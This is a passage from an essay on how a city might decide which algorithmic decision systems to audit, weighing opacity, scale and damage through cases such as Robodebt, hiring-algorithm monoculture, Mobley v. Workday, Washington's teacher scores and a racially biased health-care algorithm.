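- The system relies on a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- People can change the facts in question.
- They can do so cheaply.
- The change raises their score without making them more deserving.

Age and past convictions fail the second condition, so a court could print Dressel and Farid's formula on its forms without helping defendants game it. Prison officials have a better argument for keeping the LSI–R secret, because a prisoner can easily lie about his friends' criminal records. That risk justifies checking the answers or hiding the weights of a few questions, but not hiding the purpose of the whole questionnaire.

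Criteria that are easy to game also tend to be bad ones. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants committed staff. Anybody can meet a requirement of ten hours of volunteering, so it is a poor measure of commitment, but hardly anyone will fake ten hours a week over five years. One exception is the practice of identifying gang members by watching a hideout, which may be very accurate until the gang hears about it and moves. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best one available.

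The case of Washington's schools suggests that secrecy may not even prevent gaming. O'Neil reports that people justified the hidden formula partly as a way to prevent it, yet every teacher knew that test scores counted heavily. Newspapers later found high rates of erasures on the tests at forty-one schools, a sign that staff may have corrected pupils' answers. Wysocki suspected that her new pupils had arrived with inflated scores, which would have made their progress under her look like decline. The district called the evidence "suggestive" but not conclusive, and her dismissal stood. If she was right, the secrecy failed to stop the cheating and made it harder for her to show how the cheating had affected her score.

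The trade-secret defence is that companies will not invest in better systems if competitors can copy them. Cofone and Strandburg find this weak when an agency builds or commissions its own system, since the public has already paid for the work. It is stronger for a product sold to many customers, such as the SAS software. Even then, competitors can normally limit trade secrecy by buying a product and taking it apart, but they cannot do this with thousands of separate decisions about teachers. Buyers also struggle to judge what they are getting, and Houston never checked, so secrecy can protect a bad product as easily as a clever one.

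Their remedy begins with disclosing how outcomes are spread across social groups and how often the system errs in each direction for each group, neither of which would help cheats or competitors. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In their example, a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time is wrong about 3 percent of one group and 35 percent of another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22 percent of the total. COMPAS had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders and more often wrongly cleared white ones. A deployer whose results were uneven across groups would have to justify them or disclose more, if necessary only to an auditor, an agency or a court. In their view, a deployer with no error figures has already failed.

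The error figures may be harder to get than this suggests, since employers, for example, don't know how the applicants they reject would have performed. Cofone and Strandburg grant that deployers will often have to settle for estimates from test data or from a closer review of some cases. Their answer to the two defences still holds up well and is useful for a screen. If a deployer says that the formula must stay hidden from the public, that is a reason to let an auditor see it, since an auditor can keep it secret, and the deployer should not get an exemption.

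The paper also assumes that disclosure to the public or to an oversight body leads to accountability. It states this assumption and leaves the problem for others. Australia's experience shows how much can go wrong between disclosure and accountability.

### Robodebt, a rule anyone could understand

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Its central rule was to take a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and claim back any benefits that income would have ruled out, unless the person could prove otherwise.

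Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. Averaging could produce a false debt for anyone whose earnings varied, as they do for many people who need benefits for part of a year.

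In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

There is a good case that Robodebt was opaque to the people it billed. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that officials had left the dedicated helpline's number out of the first letters and had not clearly explained that they would average a person's income if she didn't supply fortnightly figures. To supply them, she might need payslips from years earlier. The Royal Commission found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, but didn't publish it. Terry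 Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, others with the same complaint couldn't cite them. Robodebt fails the question about reasons and, in practice, the one about contesting the result.

But the formula itself was never much of a secret. Journalists and welfare advocates were explaining the averaging error by January 2017, and the Ombudsman described the method in a public report that April. The government went on using it for more than two and a half years after that, until it conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. A screener who asked only whether the formula was secret would have let the scheme pass.

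Both readings are partly right, because the rule was clear but the letters and the legal position were not. The second reading is still stronger evidence against opacity as a warning sign. The harm came from bad arithmetic and from making people disprove their debts, and both were plain from the procedure. Better letters would have spared some people but would not have changed the rule. By contrast, users of Burrell's spam filter can't see how it works, and its makers have good reason to keep spammers from finding out, but an error usually means only a lost email.

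### What an audit would add

Opacity is a better guide to how much an outside audit would add. When people can see their data, get reasons for decisions and win appeals, they find many of the errors themselves, and lawyers and journalists find more, so an auditor will partly repeat their work. An audit adds more when people can do none of this, because it may be the only check on the system.

In Houston, an auditor who recalculated fifty scores would have done what neither the teachers nor the district had been able to do. An audit of COMPAS would have added less, because researchers already had scores and outcomes, though an auditor with access could have quickly settled the dispute over whether it used 137 inputs or six. By 2018, an audit of Robodebt's formula would have repeated what the Ombudsman had told Australians the year before. The legal advice was hidden, and only an auditor with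 the power to demand it would have added much.

A screener can therefore use the four answers to order the queue. If two systems look equally harmful, auditors should start with the one nobody else can check. A clear formula should not take a system off the list, because Robodebt had one. If a system is open and plainly doing harm, the city already knows enough to stop it and shouldn't wait for an audit.

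## Testing for scale

O'Neil measures the reach of the LSI–R by counting the states that use it. She could also have counted the prisoners who fill it in each year, or calculated the share of defendants whose judges see a score. Scale is the only one of her tests that produces a number, but a screener has to choose what to count and then get the figure from whoever holds it.

### Four ways to count

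| Measure | How to count it | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|
| People affected now | Different people the system judged in the past year, including those it passed | The deployer |
| People who could be affected | Everyone the deployer might use it on, plus the people its other customers might | The deployer for its own group, the vendor for the rest |
| Share of a market | Decisions that involve the system, divided by all decisions of that kind | Usually nobody, so a regulator has to combine vendors' figures with official statistics |
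| Institutions sharing a model | Organisations whose decisions depend on the same model | The vendor |

Market share is the hardest to determine. According to figures cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue, a seller of hiring software, in May 2023. HireVue's share of large employers may be very different from its share of job applications, because a company that uses it for one graduate scheme counts as much as one that uses it for every vacancy.

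The number of institutions that use a system is easy to count, except for the deployer. For example, an employer that bought a personality test may not know who else bought it.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a thousand qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30 percent of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million, so almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same model and pass mark, they all reject the same 300 people.

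Both cases produce 3,000 wrongful rejections, so counting rejections can't distinguish them. If the mistakes are independent, 97 percent of applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them also get an interview somewhere. With the shared model, 700 applicants are never wrongly rejected, while the other 300 can't get an interview anywhere.

Between these extremes, the number of separate models matters more than the number of employers. If five of the ten employers use one vendor's model and five use another's, and the two models err independently, 9 percent of qualified applicants are rejected by every employer. A third independent model would reduce that to 2.7 percent, while an eleventh employer using one of the existing models would leave it at 9 percent.

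The 30 percent figure holds only if every company uses the same deterministic system and the same hiring criteria. Bommasani and co-authors explained in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that, under these conditions, each applicant is either accepted by every company or rejected by every company. When companies have different needs or hiring managers have different preferences, an applicant rejected by one company may be accepted by another.

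### What researchers have found

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied it with a mathematical model of hiring. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a ranking from a single vendor. The firms then take turns, in random order, hiring their highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the firms can end up with worse hires overall even if the vendor's ranking is more accurate than any firm's own. Each firm does better by switching to the vendor's ranking, but the firms then repeat one another's mistakes. The result is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often this happens. Still, it means that even excellent accuracy figures from a vendor are not enough to decide whether many employers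 should use the same product.

A shared ranking doesn't shut people out the way a shared pass mark does, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm moves down the list. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore looks at who ends up with a job when algorithms rank every candidate. If there are ten jobs, ten people will get them whether the employers use one ranking or ten, so sharing a ranking need not leave more people unemployed. But it can still affect who is left out and why. The same paper retells the case of Kyle Behm, who kept getting rejected and eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. An audit could find that fault even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

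Monoculture may also benefit applicants in some ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Peng and Garg (2024), who found that monoculture can help people identify jobs they could get, but can also make outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

The best evidence from real applications is the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose clients had job applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random profiles in its database, then used the model to recommend applicants. The researchers treated applicants the model did not recommend as rejected, because each position drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all. The records cover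 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Ten percent of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications overall. At that rate, independent decisions would leave about 3 percent of people with no recommendation after four applications and 0.02 percent after ten. In a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, the researchers also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. This comparison followed a method that Toups and colleagues used in 2023 to study deployed machine-learning systems.

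The figure for ten applications is based on only the 522 applicants who applied for exactly ten positions, so 4 percent is about 21 people. Eighty-four percent of all applicants applied for just one position.

Few of these people had been assessed by the same model twice, because although employers shared 42 of the models, applicants seldom applied to two employers that used the same one. The overlap seems to have come largely from shared data, because pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore affect nearly a year of applications. A screener who checks only whether two employers use the same model would miss this.

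Bommasani and colleagues also couldn't tell how many of the rejections were mistakes, because they had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Ten unconnected recruiters might also all reject a weak candidate. The researchers compared their results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. But the applications were designed to be equally appealing, which removed much of the reason for separate recruiters to agree, so the comparison can't show how much of the pymetrics pattern came from having a single vendor.

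To simulate how completely applicants could be shut out, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of them through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. Every one of them received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually applied for. With that limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This is much milder than the example of ten employers with one model, because using one vendor made the search longer but did not close the whole market to anyone in the sample.

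Vendors that look separate can also produce similar results. Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from different companies may reject the same people, especially if they share training data or an underlying model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies LLM agents in a freight market. The agents made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether the similarity lasted depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded. Hiring may lack feedback that could reduce such similarity, since employers rarely find out about the good applicants they turned away.

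### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is an African American man over forty with a disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself for discrimination. Employers use Workday's software to collect and process job applications, and can turn on features that help them screen applicants. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley also alleges in his complaint that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, though Workday says the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

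In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to go ahead. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she cited the number of rejections and the fact that some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. The number alone is weak evidence of a shared model. If every employer independently rejected 98 percent of its applicants, 13 percent of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. The speed is better evidence that software was involved, but an employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could also produce a rejection within an hour. Lin later excluded applicants whom the software had screened only by criteria the employer had chosen.

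Her May 2025 decision, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), let Mobley notify other applicants over forty that they could join his age discrimination claim. It covered people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended, if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage, so the court did not decide whether the software discriminates.

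Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so notices could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits in her definition, and that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The 1.1 billion figure includes every rejection made through the platform, even those made with no AI feature on. It also counts applications rather than people, and one person may have sent hundreds.

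The case grew in July 2025, when Lin extended the group to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers using its AI features. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. The following month she refused Workday an immediate appeal over the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

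Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), citing Workday's latest filings, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it said would "sweep in millions of applicants". She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

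A screener could reach very different answers about scale from these documents. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but they can switch the AI features on or off. In the plaintiffs' own statements, 112 of the employers had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. If Workday's other customers enabled these features at a similar rate, which nobody has shown, its customer list overstates the features' reach about fivefold. Workday also says that two companies built the three features now at issue and trained them on different data, so even the 112 may not share one model.

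Workday also argues that applicants got the same result, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. That proves little, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections.

Far more useful figures than the 1.1 billion probably exist. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also retrieve each applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Its contracts restrict access to applicants' personal data, but a regulator could ask for a count of customers and scored applications without seeing any names.

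### Setting a threshold

A numerical threshold is hard to argue with, but it can exempt systems with serious consequences for the people they cover. If a city audited only systems used to judge more than 10,000 people a year, it would miss the scores behind 206 dismissals in Washington, which covered only about 4,000 teachers. The same threshold would exempt Eckerd's review of 1,500 open child welfare cases in Hillsborough County, where the worst outcome was losing a child.

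The same threshold would also cover any popular spam filter or shopping site. O'Neil imagines a fault that makes Amazon recommend lawn care books to teenage girls. Clicks would plummet, and the company would adjust the algorithm. The fault might reach millions of people without harming any of them much, yet the city would audit Amazon's recommendations before Washington's teacher scores.

A lower threshold would cover more trivial systems, and a higher one would miss more dangerous ones. At 1,000 people, the city would have to audit both the teacher and child welfare systems, along with many trivial ones. At 45 million users, the EU's threshold for online platforms, it would audit none of its own systems. No number works well, because the harm to each person varies too much between systems. Missing a small, dangerous system is worse than auditing a trivial one, because no audit follows to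 correct the mistake.

The result also depends on whether the city adds up the entries that share a vendor. The average pymetrics client received about 6,700 applications a year through the system, under the threshold of 10,000, but the vendor handled about a million.

The city should not pool the outcomes in the same way. US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, pymetrics' recommendations met that standard for every racial group. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions fell short for black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Pooling is a good way to measure the vendor's reach, but it can hide disparities in individual jobs.

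Scale is more useful for choosing between systems that could all do serious harm. Auditing a model that 150 employers share may cost little more than auditing one that a single employer uses, and any fault in the model itself matters to all 150. The auditor would still have to check how particular employers use the model.

### Models that could grow

O'Neil counts small models as meeting the test for scale if they are "primed to grow." That would make the test nearly useless for screening, since a vendor can sell almost any software to another customer. Most systems are already opaque by her standard, so only the test for damage would narrow the list.

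O'Neil has good reason to consider how large a system could become. At first only Hillsborough County used Eckerd's tool, but within a few years it was spreading to other states. By the time a system is large, many agencies have paid for it and trained their staff to use it, so a fault is harder to correct.

But somebody has to forecast that growth, and a start-up may promise investors a national market while assuring a city that its product is only a pilot. The screener can avoid judging these predictions by asking for evidence of growth already under way, namely signed contracts, the current number of customers and any written plan to extend a trial.

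A system that grows after its first screening should be screened again. A city could require the vendor to report when the number of customers or people judged has doubled since the last screening. The vendor has to be the one to report because a deployer wouldn't know about other customers. If a hiring tool had three customers, the city would record three, add any contracts already signed, and screen the tool again at six.

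## Testing for damage

A city has to rely mostly on the test for damage to shorten its list, and this test is also the hardest of the three to apply in advance. A large part of an audit's purpose is to find out whether a system harms people, so a city that required proof of harm before ordering an audit would need the audit's results first.

This question wouldn't be easy to answer even without the secrecy that O'Neil says makes it "extra hard". A screener could read all of a benefits system's code and still not know how many people had wrongly lost their money.

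### Harm done and harm possible

"Damage" can mean the harm a system has already done, or the stakes, which are what a person could lose if the system misjudged them. Sarah Wysocki, the Washington teacher, stood to lose her livelihood, but O'Neil reports that she was out of work for only a few days before a school in a wealthy part of northern Virginia hired her. The harm done in the book's opening example was therefore fairly mild. But nobody could have known she would find work so quickly when the district dismissed her, and a teacher without a principal to vouch for her might never have taught again.

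The damage test needs a scale of severity, because almost any error harms somebody. In INFORMS's *Victimized by WMD* (2017), the columnist Vijay Mehrotra describes how his bank cancelled a credit card payment and locked him out of his account while he was in Madrid. He concludes that the bank's fraud model meets all three tests, because no employee could explain the block, the bank has tens of millions of customers, and a late payment could have been expensive. His conclusion is defensible under O'Neil's wording. But he lost a couple of hours on the phone and risked a late charge, and a city that can afford five audits a year shouldn't use one on harm that small.

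The following scale grades the worst thing that could plausibly happen to one person after a wrong result.

| Question | Low | Serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the person lose? | Time or a small sum | A job, a loan, a benefit, extra medical care | Liberty, a child, life |
| Can anyone undo the loss? | Yes, within days | Yes, after months or at a cost to the person | No |
| Who bears it? | People who can easily go elsewhere | People with few alternatives | People with no alternative and little to fall back on |
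| Is there an appeal? | Yes, before the decision takes effect | Yes, but only afterwards | None, or one that hardly ever changes the result |

The first row counts most. If its answer is grave, the stakes are high whatever the other answers are, because winning an appeal can't give back time already spent in jail. If its answer is low, the stakes are low. If its answer is "serious", one grave answer in the other three rows is enough to make the stakes high. The stakes are low for Mehrotra's bank but high for Eckerd's child-abuse model, because a family could lose a child.

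The third row is there because the same error hurts some people more than others. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly to hire retail and call-centre workers, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build such tools. The usual statistical measures of fairness can't detect this difference because they compare people within a single system.

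He also thinks the lack of an appeal is often the root cause of the harm. Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan says systems of this kind often rely on flawed data and give people no chance to appeal. Appeals need staff, which reduces the savings from automation, so deployers have a reason to leave them out.

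### Washington's teachers and their pupils

When Michelle Rhee took charge of Washington's schools, only 8 percent of eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics. In 2009 she introduced IMPACT, which gave each teacher a yearly score from 100 to 400. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) explains how the district calculated it. For most teachers, three-quarters of the score came from lesson observations, typically three by a school administrator and two by a visiting expert. For reading and mathematics teachers in grades 4 to 8, the observations counted for a quarter and a value-added estimate counted for half.

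The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175. Those who scored from 175 to 249 had one year to reach 250 or lose their jobs. Teachers who scored 350 or more could earn a bonus of up to $25,000.

A value-added model predicts each pupil's results in this year's tests from earlier results and facts about the child and her classmates. It then scores the teacher on the average gap between the actual and predicted results. When the score is based on only one class, luck matters a great deal. Suppose events outside school, such as an illness or a house move, typically shift a pupil's result by 10 points in either direction. Averaged over 25 pupils, they shift the teacher's score by about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). If teachers' real effects also typically differ by 2 points, half of the variation in their scores is luck.

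O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher on 25 or 30 pupils. Her most striking evidence comes from New York, where one teacher's score rose from 6 to 96 in a year and a chart of successive scores looked almost random. She gives no such chart for Washington.

Washington's weighting made a bad value-added score very hard to overcome. The district marked each component from 1 to 4, so a teacher with the lowest value-added mark and full marks for everything else would have scored exactly 250. Any lower total would have put her under threat of dismissal, so a fifth-grade teacher like Wysocki could lose her job despite excellent reviews.

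O'Neil writes as if the value-added model had picked out all 206 teachers the district dismissed in 2011. But about 83 percent of general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, according to Dee and Wyckoff. If the dismissed teachers were typical, the model contributed to only about 35 of the dismissals. The true number could be higher or lower, which is a good reason not to ask a screener to count the people harmed. O'Neil also says nobody can appeal to a WMD. Washington did revise some ratings, though rarely, especially after the first year. Rare revisions could mean few errors or weak appeals, and a screener couldn't tell which.

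There is also evidence that IMPACT did some good. Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just below 250 with those who scored just above. The two groups were nearly identical, except that only the lower-scoring group faced dismissal. The threat raised the share who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations, a moderate gain compared with the usual differences between teachers. The prospect of a permanent pay rise had a similar effect on strong teachers (0.24). Cheating on the tests doesn't seem to explain these results, because they held when the researchers excluded all teachers with a value-added score.

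However, the researchers measured improvement with IMPACT's own scores, so a teacher who had merely learned what observers liked to see would count as having improved. The comparison also left out the teachers the district had dismissed, so it can't show whether Wysocki and the others deserved to be dismissed. Emma Brown of the Washington Post, quoted in Di Carlo's *Incentives And Behavior In DC's Teacher Evaluation System*, noted that the study was "silent about whether the incentives have translated into improved student achievement."

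Education Next's *D.C.'s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* (2017) summarises a newer article by Dee and Wyckoff and reports that 90 percent of the turnover among low-performing teachers was in high-poverty schools. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, which covers a revised version of IMPACT, found again that the threat of dismissal made weaker teachers more likely to leave, but describes the evidence that returning teachers improved as "qualified". Blazar, Adnot and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Responses to Teacher Evaluation Incentives*, found that Black teachers new to the job faced the most dismissal threats and the fewest rewards, and that neither changed their behaviour, while White newcomers responded strongly, particularly to the threats.

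Whether IMPACT did damage therefore depends on whose interest counts. O'Neil asks whether a model works against "the subject's interest", and the subjects here are teachers, some of whom lost their jobs over a very noisy score. The system was supposed to serve the pupils, who seem to have gained on average, though the effect could differ from school to school. A poor school benefits when a weak teacher leaves, but when Wysocki left, her pupils lost a good teacher to a richer district.

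A screener doesn't have to resolve this. The pupils' gains are a reason to keep some form of IMPACT, but they don't justify skipping the audit. Most of the system ran without value-added scores, so an auditor could have checked whether the district needed them for the rest.

### A health-care algorithm that looked fair

US health systems also use scores to choose patients for special care programmes, which offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex illnesses. Unlike the people who lost out in Washington, patients who are passed over may not know it. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people a year by 2019. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

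The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

At the cut-off for the top 3 percent, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

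The cause was the outcome that the developer had chosen to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people's care usually costs more, but among insured patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients. The researchers suggest that some Black patients found it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also contributed.

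Ordinary checks would have missed the problem. The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The harm was that patients were not offered help, so nobody received a rejection letter. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem only because they had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, a combination that outsiders rarely get.

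The developer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In a test with the researchers, it predicted a mixture of health and cost instead, and the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84 percent. In 2019 the developer and the researchers were still planning to build the improvement into a later version.

Other researchers have since drawn on the case to develop methods for finding similar faults. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether what a model predicts is a suitable stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs, which can be answered without patient data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that its developers say can identify the biased cost measure from 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. *Risk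 scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies.

A cheaper test helps only if somebody knows which algorithms to use it on. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an organisation that pays for care says it uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", and a professional body asks for more information on which ones are in use.

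A screener looking for harm already done would have passed the 2019 software, which had a helpful purpose and no known victims. One using the scale of stakes would have flagged it, because missing out on extra medical care is serious and a patient could hardly appeal against a score she had never heard of.

### Better than the people it replaces?

Deployers may object that a flawed system can still be an improvement. In *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, a largely sympathetic review of the book, Collins (2017) asks whether an algorithm should be judged against perfection or against the system it replaces. He agrees that Washington's teacher scores were botched, but argues that O'Neil concentrates on people whom algorithms wrongly reject and pays much less attention to the errors that humans made before.

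One of Collins's examples is ZestFinance, a payday lender that typically charged 60 percent less than the industry standard. It used unusual clues to creditworthiness, including whether applicants capitalised words correctly. O'Neil objects that bad spellers, who are more likely to be poor, paid more. Collins replies that they probably still paid less than they would have elsewhere, and that she leaves out the people who got the cheapest loans.

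The best-known numbers on his side come from bail, where a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

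But a simulation assumes that courts follow the algorithm. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more biased than judges' discretion. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, a difference that an audit of the formula alone would have missed.

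Comparing judges with an algorithm also means taking for granted that people can justifiably be jailed on a prediction. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people that dangerous. If they are right, an algorithm could outperform every judge in the state and still send people to jail who shouldn't be there. However, the survey measures what people say they would prefer, and another method might produce a different value for liberty.

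O'Neil anticipated the comparison with humans. She grants that loan officers and hiring managers used to exclude entire races, but argues that human decision-making has "one chief virtue. It can evolve." Automated systems stay the same until engineers change them. If colleges had automated admissions in the early 1960s, she writes, few women would be going to college today, because the model would have learned mainly from successful men.

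Collins disagrees with O'Neil most on this point. He asks for evidence that people adapt, and says that programmes to remove bias from workplaces have shown little sign of working. He argues that engineers can at least repair software, citing efforts to fix facial recognition systems that failed on non-white faces.

The health-care case mostly supports him. Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, and could see information about each patient that might have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent. Changing what the software predicted would have raised the share of Black patients far more than doctors' judgment did.

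O'Neil has a stronger case when something unusual happens. Alkhatib and Bernstein, quoted by Narayanan, observe that an official who meets a novel case can use it to rethink the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training. Judges often overrule risk scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as a young defendant's lesser culpability. In one study, only the 10 percent of judges who were best at overriding an algorithm made more accurate decisions than it did.

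People can adapt only if their employer lets them. A former Facebook moderator told a journalist about a photograph of a white family with a Black child. The caption called the child a pet, but the moderator could not persuade her manager to remove the post because no written rule covered the combination of picture and words. The developer of the health-care software corrected it only after outsiders found the fault. Both people and software can improve, but somebody has to look for the errors and have the power to act on them.

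None of this gives a deployer good grounds for skipping the screen. Checking whether software beats human judgment means comparing their error rates, which takes the kind of data an auditor collects. Collins's objection would be much stronger against a ban, but a flagged system only has to be audited, and it can keep running in the meantime if it is better than what came before. O'Neil accepts the other half of his argument, since she says human evaluations of teachers need audits too. A city that screened only software would give its departments a reason to go back to unexamined human judgment.

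### What a screener can ask

Some of O'Neil's wordings of the damage test are impractical to apply before an audit. Asking whether a model is unfair invites an argument about values. For example, O'Neil objects to the personal questions in the LSI–R, but Collins answers that courts exclude such facts only when deciding guilt and routinely consider them in sentencing, as when a lawyer describes a client's hard upbringing. Someone screening forty systems can't settle that dispute.

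The stakes are much easier to establish. A deployer knows what it does to people with bad scores, and can describe the worst case on a form without admitting that it has ever happened. The screener should also ask, as the health-care checklist does, what the system predicts and what the deployer actually wants to know. The answers were "cost" and "illness" for the 2019 software, and "test results" and "good teaching" for IMPACT. A gap between the two answers gives the auditor a place to start, but it doesn't prove harm, since almost every model uses some stand-in.

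Existing evidence of harm, such as a pattern of successful complaints, should be enough to flag a system, but a lack of evidence should never clear one. When a deployer can't say what happens to people after a bad score, the screener should treat the stakes as high. Otherwise a deployer could escape an audit by not keeping records.

This version of the test will still miss some cases of unequal treatment. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and an investigation found that these neighbourhoods were home to less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white residents. Narayanan considers that unjust, because Amazon's focus on cost reproduced old patterns of segregation. Yet each person left out lost only a little convenience, so the system would score low on the scale and pass. To catch such cases, a city would need a separate question about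 unequal treatment, as well as figures on who gets the service.

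## Checking for feedback loops

The deployer of a high-stakes system often offers evidence that it works, such as an accuracy rate or a list of the fraud cases it caught. A screener needs to know where that evidence came from, because some systems help produce the facts that deployers use to check them.

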